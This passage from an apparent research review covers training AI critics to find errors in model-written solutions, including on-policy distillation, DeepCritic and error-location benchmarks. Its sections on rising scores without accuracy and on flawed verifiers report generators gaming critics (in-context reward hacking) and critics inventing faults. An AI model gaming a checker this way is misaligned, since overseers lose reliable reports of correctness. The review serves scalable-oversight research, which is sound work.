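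In one test problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The generator had to find the whole-number part of the limit. It took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010, which an untrained critic accepted. The correct answer is 1347, because later terms among the first 2,020 enter more of the averages and so count for more. A critic with a correct solution in its prompt only has to detect that the generator gave every term the same weight.

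### Matching the informed copy token by token

The copy with the correct solution acts as a teacher. Training on a problem goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a verdict and an explanation.
3. The teacher reads the same material plus the reference solution. At each point in the critic's text, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
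4. Training moves the critic's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This is called on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the model in training and not from the teacher. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the generator's solution and $y^\star$ for the reference solution. With $V_\theta$ for the critic's probabilities and $V^\star$ for the teacher's, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x,y,y^\star)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

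$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Wu and Raghunathan use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two, $M$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\sum P\log\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac12\sum Q\log\frac{Q}{M}$$

Suppose the critic is about to write its verdict and gives "correct" a probability of 80%, while the teacher gives it 10%, and both give the rest to "incorrect". The divergence at that point is about 0.28. Where the two assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero and the critic gets no training signal.

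The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the ground truth, as in the first stage of Critique-RL. That reward is a single number for the whole critique, while the first term compares the critic with the teacher at every token and so can also shape the explanation.

The critic learns which features of an attempt tend to draw objections from a teacher that sees the solution, but it can't learn the solution itself this way. Suppose it can't tell two kinds of flawed attempt apart, and the teacher objects to step 3 in 70% of them and to step 5 in the rest. The critic then matches the teacher best by putting most of its probability on step 3 and less on step 5. To do better, it has to find something in the attempt that distinguishes the two kinds.

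The formula doesn't check whether the teacher's objection is real, so if the teacher makes up a fault, the critic learns to make it up too.

### How much a correct solution helps

The method works only if the teacher is better than the critic at finding faults. Studies of other models suggest that a reference solution usually helps, but often not by much. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to name the first wrong step in solutions to competition problems. A reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.3% to 43.7% and that of Llama 3.1 405B from 24.1% to 39.5%. On a set of school problems, however, it lowered the accuracy of one model specialized in mathematics from 45.0% to 30.4%.

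One difficulty is that the reference solution may use a different method from the student's. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on the competition problems and Llama reached 47.9%.

Knowing the right answer also makes it possible to reject a solution without finding its mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first error in flawed solutions, with and without the correct final answer:

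| Step the model named | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first wrong step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| A later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| An earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| None | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Seeing the answer reduced the share of flawed solutions that the model missed by 22 points, but increased the share in which it identified the right step by only 12 points. A teacher that sees the answer would therefore improve a critic's verdicts more than its explanations.

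In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, the model that Wu and Raghunathan used as critic and generator. They gave it a reference solution and asked it to quote the errors in a smaller model's wrong solutions. Its quotations came within five sentences of a confirmed error in 22% to 27% of the solutions, depending on the task, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-8B sometimes failed because it paraphrased or broke the output format, so it may have noticed more errors than these figures suggest.

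Maniparambil and colleagues also found that errors in a solution barely affect the probabilities a model assigns to its text, even with the reference in the prompt. The model finds errors much better when it writes a critique. In self-trained verification, the teacher only assigns probabilities to the text of the critic's critique. If the critic starts by objecting to a correct step, the teacher can change the probabilities of what comes next, but it doesn't look for the error by writing a critique of its own. Maniparambil and colleagues recommend having a model write a critique first and adding it to the teacher's prompt. Nobody has reported trying this with self-trained verification.

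### Why the teacher's own text didn't work

Wu and Raghunathan tried the more obvious method of fine-tuning the critic to reproduce critiques written by the teacher, and found no gain. They suggest that this only teaches the critic to continue text that the teacher began, while in use it has to continue its own text.

Small departures from what the teacher would write add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would not have written, 63% of critiques contain at least one such token after 100 tokens, and the critic has had no practice continuing from there. On-policy distillation gives it that practice because the teacher responds to what the critic actually wrote, including bad openings.

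Imitating better-informed critiques didn't raise final accuracy in the CTRL experiments either. But Wu and Raghunathan's comparison isn't fully controlled, because their full method includes the verdict reward and they don't report fine-tuning on the teacher's text with that reward. They also don't claim that on-policy methods are better in general.

### Five training signals side by side

The main experiment kept the generator fixed and changed only how the critic was trained. The generator revised its solution after each rejection, until the critic accepted a solution or 20 rounds had passed.

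The problems came from DAPO, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Wu and Raghunathan kept only those that Qwen3-8B mostly failed. The model had solved each "Hard" problem in at least one but fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and each "Hardest" problem in none. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each group, and ran the loop 32 times on each problem.

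| Training | What the critic learned from | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | soon stalled |
| Verdict reward | whether its verdicts were right | slight gain |
| Meta-verifier reward | GPT-5.2's grades for its feedback, as an additional reward | little effect |
| Fine-tuning | critiques written by the teacher | no gain |
| Self-trained verification | the teacher's probabilities and the verdict reward | up to double |

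In the last round, the generator with the self-trained critic reached 27.4% on the Hard problems and 5.5% on the Hardest. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% and 2.7% without a critic.

The "up to double" figure applies to the Hardest problems. On the Hard ones, the untrained critic appears to have reached 20.6%, so training it raised accuracy by about a third. The comparison with the larger model also used unequal computation, since Qwen3-32B got a single attempt while the smaller generator could write up to 21 solutions and receive 20 critiques.

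The meta-verifier row is weak evidence about DeepSeek's method because Wu and Raghunathan didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead. They also worked with a small model and problems with final answers, while DeepSeek trained a much larger model on proofs. A small critic may describe a real fault so rarely that even accurate grades give it little to learn from. In that case, the teacher's feedback on each token would help most, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

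The gains were larger on SciKnowEval, a benchmark of questions in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Wu and Raghunathan again sorted the questions by how often Qwen3-8B got them right:

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| With an untrained critic | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| With a self-trained critic | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9% | 25.1% |
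| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The untrained critic made almost no difference, but the trained one raised accuracy on the Hardest questions to 14 times that of the unaided generator. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the lack of good critics is a bottleneck in many subjects, but they don't explain why science benefits so much more than mathematics. The critic may have learned facts from the teacher, whose text draws on the reference solutions, and passed them to the generator as feedback. A critic can be very useful in this way without being much better at finding faults in unfamiliar material.

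### Rising scores without rising accuracy

The untrained critic gave the generator's solutions higher scores from round to round, but the solutions became no more accurate. Wu and Raghunathan call this in-context reward hacking. Neither model's parameters change, but the generator keeps revising in response to the critic and ends up with wrong solutions that look more plausible.

The stopping rule can make this worse even if the revisions are no more plausible than before. Suppose a critic has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong solution in each round, and the generator never finds the right answer. After 20 rounds, the critic will have accepted a wrong solution to 99% of the problems. Even a critic that accepts a wrong solution in only 5% of single reviews will have accepted one for 64% of the problems after 20 rounds.

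To test this, Wu and Raghunathan compared coverage, the share of solutions accepted so far, with precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. At the same coverage, the self-trained critic's precision was three to five times as high as the untrained critic's. Its precision also rose as it accepted more solutions, so later acceptances were right more often than early ones. The untrained critic's precision did not improve in this way with additional rounds.

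### Better verdicts or better explanations

A critic could improve the final answers just by stopping the loop at the right time. To measure the value of its explanations, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the ground truth and varied only the feedback. In the simplest version, the generator read only "Your solution appears to be incorrect." Explanations from the untrained critic added 5.2 points to final accuracy on the Hard problems, and explanations from the self-trained critic added another 3.2.

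When the critics gave their own verdicts, the self-trained critic led by 6.8 points. Better explanations may therefore account for just under half of that lead and better verdicts for the rest, though the two effects aren't necessarily additive.

The published critiques are consistent with this. The trained critic firmly and correctly rejects wrong solutions, but its reasons are often vague and sometimes wrong. On the sequence problem, it rejected the answer 1010 and attributed the error to the recursive averaging, but didn't mention that some terms count for more than others.

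Another problem is to count the triples $(a,b,c)$ of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ is not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but the generator gave 54. The untrained critic first rejected the solution, then computed 54 itself and accepted it. The trained critic kept its rejection and mentioned divisibility by 4, which is where the solution went wrong. But its feedback also directed the generator to consider impossible cases, in which two factors are even but "not both divisible by 2".

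In a problem about a slow watch, the trained critic objected to an elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculated the correct time as 140 hours. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch such invented faults, and self-trained verification has no equivalent. The generator can still benefit because a rejection makes it try again, but a person who relied on the explanation would look for the error in the wrong place.

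### Smaller critics for a larger generator

Wu and Raghunathan also trained critics with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters to advise the 8-billion-parameter generator. Before training, neither did better than the generator reviewing its own work. After training, the results were:

| Critic | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 20.6% |
| 1.7B, self-trained | 21.7% |
| 4B, self-trained | 26.4% |
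| 8B, self-trained | 27.4% |

The 4B critic was only 1 point behind one twice its size. The trained 1.7B critic did slightly better than the untrained 8B one, so a trained critic about a fifth of the generator's size can help the generator as much as reviewing its own answers does.

This is encouraging for scalable oversight, since the supervisor will often be the weaker model. Weak critics also advise a stronger model in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), but those critics had no special training. However, the small critics here learned from problems that already had reference solutions, and the researchers tested them on problems of the same kind. The experiment doesn't show that they could supervise work for which nobody can write a solution.

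### Training the generator with the critic in the loop

The generator in these experiments had never been trained to use feedback. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained it in the loop with the self-trained critic, keeping the critic fixed and rewarding the generator for a correct final solution. They call this verifier-in-the-loop training. They started from a generator that had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning.

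On the Hardest problems, the generator's accuracy in the last round reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for a generator trained with the same additional computation using ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback from the critic, also rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. This is surprising, because the generator could have earned its reward by writing poor first drafts and fixing them with the critic's feedback.

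Most of the gain didn't require the trained critic. The following figures are averages over both groups of problems:

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Starting from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, reviewing its own work | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the self-trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

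A generator that reviewed its own work during training, without reference solutions, achieved 6.1 points of the 7.5-point gain on first attempts. The self-trained critic made a bigger difference over 20 rounds, adding nearly 4 points.

In Wu and Raghunathan's set-up, the reward depends on the ground truth and not on the critic's approval, so the generator gets no reward for a wrong solution, even if the critic accepts it. This is important because rewarding approval can make answers worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training a generator to satisfy a flawed checker raised the share of its answers that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

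The critic's usefulness also depends on whether the generator has learned to revise. For the original Qwen3-8B, revising a solution worked better than writing the same number of new ones and choosing one that the critic accepted. For the generator with extra reinforcement learning but no practice in the loop, writing new solutions worked better. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to training that rewarded only first attempts. The self-trained critic was better than the untrained one at both guiding revisions and choosing among new solutions.

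### Whether the reference solution does the teaching

Researchers have used the same kind of teacher to train models that solve problems, and some control experiments raise doubts about what the reference contributes. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a fixed copy of itself. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points when the copy had a polished solution in its prompt, but also by 1.8 points when the copy had no solution and by 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem. Even without the right solution, the copy could teach the student something because it ran in a mode meant for longer reasoning, while the student answered directly during training.

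Wu and Raghunathan report no control for their critic in which the teacher sees the solution to a different problem. That control would show how much of the gain comes from the right solution and how much from the distillation itself.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, found that a teacher that sees the solution can harm the student. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to match such a teacher directly, its answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. A copy that already has the solution needs little reasoning, and the student learned to leave out reasoning it needed. Training the student to move away from the teacher raised accuracy to about 40%, even when the teacher had solutions to unrelated problems.

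A critic could go wrong in the same way. Its teacher can reject a solution by comparing only the final answer with the reference, and a critic that copies this will reject solutions without checking them. The self-trained critic must have done more than that, because the solutions it accepted were so much more accurate. The verdict reward may have helped, because it penalizes guessing. He and colleagues trained solvers, used a different divergence and tested on only 30 problems, so their result doesn't show that Wu and Raghunathan's critic failed, but it is a reason to run the missing control.

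### When the reference is wrong or doesn't exist

The teacher judges solutions much less accurately when its reference solution is wrong. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to DAPO problems. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict 91% of the time with a correct reference solution but only 60% with an incorrect one. With the incorrect reference, it accepted 36 of the 50 wrong solutions. A critic trained to match a teacher with an incorrect reference would learn to approve errors.

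Imperfect references may still be good enough. When Qwen3-32B used its own solutions as references, its verdicts were 88% accurate even though only 65% of those solutions were right. If smaller models can do this too, a critic might be able to learn from references written by its own model, at least on problems that the model can usually solve. Han and colleagues discard the teacher's wrong solutions in their training method, but that again requires known answers.

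Many tasks have no reference solution. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adapts the idea to models that judge open-ended answers. It gives the teacher a reference rubric, which is a list of criteria for the question. The teacher re-evaluates what the judging model wrote, and training puts more weight on the parts that the rubric supports. Someone still has to supply a good rubric, and the rubric doesn't include a correct answer. In mathematics, comparing against a correct answer made the flaws easier to find.

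## How well critics locate mistakes on benchmarks

The self-trained critics often rejected a wrong solution for a vague or mistaken reason, and the generator could still reach the right answer. Final accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether a critic can find an error. Some benchmarks measure this skill directly. Experts mark the first wrong step in a solution, and the critic has to name the same step, or report no error if the solution is sound.

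### One item and its score

The 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) come from twelve open models and cover problems from school to olympiad level. One problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution begins:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
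- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct answer to the problem is 152. A critic gets credit only if it names step 2. Step 3 follows validly from step 2's false result, so people could disagree about whether it is an error, but this doesn't affect the score because critics only have to find the first mistake.

Write $a_e$ for the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, and $a_c$ for the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

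$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of $a_e$, the share of errors a critic locates, and $a_c$, the share of sound solutions it accepts, whereas the more common F1 score combines precision and recall. A critic that approves everything has an $a_e$ of 0, and one that always objects has an $a_c$ of 0, so both score 0. An ordinary average would give the first critic 50%. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the hardest part of ProcessBench, where the model located 5.5% of the errors and accepted 88.0% of the sound solutions. The ordinary average of those two figures is 47%, but the harmonic mean is 10.4%.

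Checking only final answers would miss many of these errors. Among solutions that reached the correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% for school word problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems.

### DeepCritic: learning to question each step

Yang and colleagues noticed that untrained critics tend to repeat a solution's reasoning and then approve it. They set out to teach a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to examine each step more carefully. Their raw material was PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They built the training critiques with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B:

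1. The larger model critiqued one step at a time.
2. It then checked the step in a different way, or looked for flaws in its own first critique.
3. The researchers kept a solution only if the second verdict matched the human label on every step.
4. The larger model merged the two critiques of each step into one.

This produced about 4,500 critiques for the small model to imitate. For 565 of the roughly 4,100 wrong steps, the first critique approved the step and the second reversed that judgment, so the training data also included examples of correcting an earlier critique.

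The researchers then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The reward was 1 if the critic identified the step with the first error, or correctly reported no error, and 0 otherwise. They trained one version on 40,700 human-labeled solutions and another on 14,200 automatically labeled ones. To label a solution automatically, they cut it off after each step and had a model finish it several times. They labeled a step as the first error if every attempt after it failed and more than half of the attempts from each earlier step had succeeded.

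The table shows results on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and the average F1 over six test sets:

| Critic | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.4% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| After imitation | 30.2% | 75.1% | 43.0 | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 45.8% | 64.3% | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 48.0% | 71.0% | 57.2 | 67.1 |
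| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 75.5% | 46.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.1% | 92.5% | 43.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 83.8% | 53.4 | 58.2 |

Imitation added 20 points to the average, and reinforcement learning with human labels added another 13. The finished critic beat GPT-4o and the model that wrote its training examples. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size with no training as a critic, did as well as the version trained with automatic labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to reason at length before giving a verdict.

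On the hard problems, the trained critic also raised more false alarms than GPT-4o. If each reviewed 100 solutions, 90 of them sound, then at the rates in the table the trained critic would locate about 5 of the 10 errors and object to 26 sound solutions. GPT-4o would locate about 4 and object to 15. The trained critic has the higher F1 score because F1 gives flawed and sound solutions equal weight, but a person who has to read every objection might prefer GPT-4o.

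Naming the right step doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution uses $x$ for the first integer and $y^2$ for the sum, so $4x + 12 = y^2$, and then claims that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model accepts this step. The trained critic rejects it on the grounds that $y$ only has to be even. Yang and colleagues present this as a success, but the solution's claim is true. If $y = 2k$, then $k^2 = x + 3$, which is odd because $x$ is even. So $k$ is odd, and $2(k-1)$ and $2(k+1)$ are both multiples of 4. (The smallest sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where $y$ is 6.) The solution can be faulted for skipping this argument, but the critic's reason for rejecting the step is false. The critic's reward depended only on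 the step number, so training didn't discourage false reasons.

The trained critic's critiques still helped a generator. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2% after it revised the solutions that the trained critic rejected, and fell to 72.2% with an untrained critic. With the DeepSeek model as critic, accuracy reached 80.0%, even though that model was worse at locating errors on average. It often did not follow its instructions and solved the problem in its critique, so the generator could copy the answer.

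### An extra reward for saying "incorrect"

DeepCritic improved with a plain reward for correct verdicts, but *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar reward made its critic worse. This critic checks whether each sentence of an answer to a search query agrees with the supporting documents, then labels the sentence correct or incorrect. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a sentence is correct. If a document gives 1949 as the publication date of *1984*, an answer that Orwell wrote the book in 1949 may look well supported, but he wrote it in 1948.

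About 87% of the sentences in the data were correct, so a critic could earn most of the reward by approving everything. The researchers compared four ways of training it:

- Fine-tuning on human labels and explanations gave an F1 score of 33.8% on incorrect sentences (here the usual combination of precision and recall). The critic picked out the worst answer to a query 36.4% of the time.
- Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for correct labels lowered both figures.
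- Also rewarding correct judgments about the documents improved the choice of the worst answer but not the F1 score.
- Adding a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence, and a penalty for missing one, raised both figures, to 34.5% and 36.9%.

The bonus changes when it pays to object. Suppose the critic gives a sentence probability $p$ of being wrong. If every correct label earns 1, the critic should object only when $p$ is above 50%. With a bonus of $b$ for a catch and a penalty of $b$ for a miss, objecting earns $p(1+b)$ on average and approving earns $(1-p) - pb$. The critic should then object when

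$$p > \frac{1}{2+2b}$$

With $b$ at 0.5, the threshold is 33%. This matters most when errors are rare, because few sentences then look more likely to be wrong than right. Unlike the baseline in MADA-RL, the bonus depends on the critic's output, so it changes the critic's incentive.

The improvement over fine-tuning was tiny, though. The test set had 214 queries, so the gain in picking out the worst answer amounts to about one query. The F1 score is stronger evidence, because it kept rising during training with the bonus and kept falling without it.

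### Where current models stand

By December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, which left little room to tell stronger critics apart. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification.

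GPT-5 was the best critic. It scored 89.5 for judging whether a whole solution was sound, but only 69.7 for finding the first error. Asking it to mark every step, and counting the first step it marked wrong as its answer, raised the score for finding the first error to 75.7. Weaker critics failed mainly by approving almost everything.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. It also checked the critics' explanations by having a separate model compare each critique with the experts' analysis. That model's assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

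| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation | F1 with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best models at writing proofs, yet it accepted most of the invalid proofs. The test is harder than everyday use because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge. The results are from July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

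Some of those newer models do very well when they know what to look for. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), critics judged whether an AI agent's work met specific criteria. With the best set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.95. With a different set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.52, so the tools and instructions around a model can matter as much as the model. Judging work against known criteria is probably easier than finding an unknown error in a proof.

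Results outside mathematics are mixed. On the medical reasoning problems in *MedPRMBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of the untrained critics, while open models averaged about 54%. On the code-review benchmarks described earlier, the best systems found from a third to four fifths of the known bugs.

Instructions can also make a critic object too little or too much. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that a strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the plain average of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by 27 points. With ordinary prompts, smaller models often supplied a missing argument themselves and then approved the proof. One remedy was to tell the critic to repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining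 12 reviews from eight different prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight of the reviews approved it, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs.

Repeating a short review may add little. Pandit and colleagues saw no real improvement from majority votes over up to 16 short reviews by gpt-oss-20B, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score for marking steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

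### Planted errors and natural ones

A critic's score depends on where the errors come from. People can plant errors of a chosen kind and severity, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, did this for 48 solutions to olympiad problems, which critics then graded from 0 to 7. Agreement was scored so that 1 was perfect and 0 was chance, with large disagreements counting more. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. When Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors instead, the critics' agreement with the intended grades was 0.07 higher on average, so model-planted errors may make a critic look slightly better than it is.

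Natural errors from weak models are plentiful, but a high score on them can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. The two benchmarks also differ in their problems and grading standards, so the generators' strength isn't the only possible cause. Comparing generators within Hard2Verify is fairer because all three faced the same problems. All three critics in the comparison caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, more easily than those by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

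Natural errors by strong models are probably the best test for oversight, because those are the errors a supervisor will face. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closest to this. Its benchmark has 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, with 24 errors that mathematicians found while refereeing them. A critic gets credit for each reported error that matches a real one. With so few proofs, a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one critic is better than another.

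A benchmark for locating mistakes should also check the critic's explanation and how serious the error is. Kong and colleagues point out that the first error in a proof is often harmless, while a later one ruins the argument. A critic that finds the harmless error gets full marks on a first-error benchmark even if it misses the fatal one. Kong and colleagues therefore had experts mark the whole proof and separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix.

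No one has shown that any of these scores predicts how much a critic helps a human supervisor. Planted errors remain useful as a second test, because natural errors enter a benchmark only if the experts notice them.

### Wrong labels and remembered answers

Experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to label each solution and added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. The discarded solutions may include some of the subtlest errors, and leaving those out would make critics look better than they are. On physics problems in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. When a critic names a step next to the labelled one, its answer may therefore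 be as reasonable as the official label.

Reference answers can be wrong too. The same physics study found that 16 of 99 answers from *Humanity's Last Exam* were incorrect or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited, and benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the error cases it examined. A critic trained on such answers would sometimes receive no reward for a correct judgment.

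Automatic step labels also have problems. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a step-scoring model trained on automatic labels did very badly on ProcessBench, while the best result came from a model trained with large-scale step labels. DeepCritic's automatic labels worked much better, perhaps because the researchers discarded every solution for which attempts to finish it gave no clear answer.

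A critic that remembers a problem's answer can use it as a shortcut, just like a critic that is shown the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, when eight critics saw the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points, but they caught no more of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When seven of the critics were shown a solution's own wrong answer, labeled as correct, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged fell by 66 points. When the critics were given a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 points, and they usually blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

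These experiments supplied the answers openly, so they don't show how often critics rely on memory. Hard2Verify reduces that risk by using problems from 2024 onwards, 78.5% of which have no short final answer to remember. The risk is higher for ProcessBench because its problems come from popular public datasets. Before training a comparison model on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that also appear in ProcessBench. Yang and colleagues don't report doing the same for DeepCritic. The version of DeepCritic trained with human labels beat the one trained with automatic labels by 7.0 points on MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems, and by less than 4 on the other parts of ProcessBench. Overlapping problems could explain the larger gap on MATH, but so could training on similar problems.

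## Critics that are weaker than the generator or share its mistakes

Experts could mark the errors in these benchmarks because they understood the solutions. As generators improve, fewer people and models will be able to do that. A critic may then miss an error because it lacks knowledge the generator has, or because it accepts the same wrong argument. A more capable critic is less likely to lack that knowledge, but capable models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

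### A small model comments and a larger one revises

In June 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues at Rutgers University tested small critics in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They argue that commenting on an answer is easier than solving the problem or judging whether the answer is right. A small model might point out only a missing condition or a special case that needs checking, and the larger model can use its own knowledge to work out the rest.

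The first experiment involved no training. The generator answered a problem, a smaller critic commented on the answer, and the generator revised it. A 3.8-billion-parameter critic advised a 14-billion-parameter generator on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A 1.7B critic advised an 8B generator on AIME competition problems.

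| Test | One attempt | One attempt, revised | Any of 16 attempts right | Any of 16 right, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40.0% of the problems alone, far fewer than the generator it was critiquing. But the generator's gain on one attempt was only two problems out of 60 on AIME and about three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, and it was large only on IFEval.

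The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of sixteen answers is right. This measure is generous, especially for multiple choice. GPQA questions have four options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. The critiques could therefore have raised this score just by making the generator's answers more varied. A user would still have to pick the right answer out of the sixteen.

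Jin and colleagues did not test a generator that revises without a critique, or one that criticizes its own answer, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic. Another of their tests suggests that a second attempt matters a lot on IFEval. Where they could, they picked a critique that had led the generator to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it for all sixteen answers to the same problem. At least one revised answer was still right on 88.0% of the problems, which preserves 10 of the 13 points gained with ordinary critiques. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 83.3%, slightly lower than without revision. This evidence is weak because many problems may have had no harmful critique to pick.

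The same test also suggests that the scores are noisy. With one attempt there is only one critique, so picking the "best" or the "worst" should make no difference, but the IFEval scores were 73.8% and 68.3%. Either chance can produce a gap this large, or the selection did not work as described.

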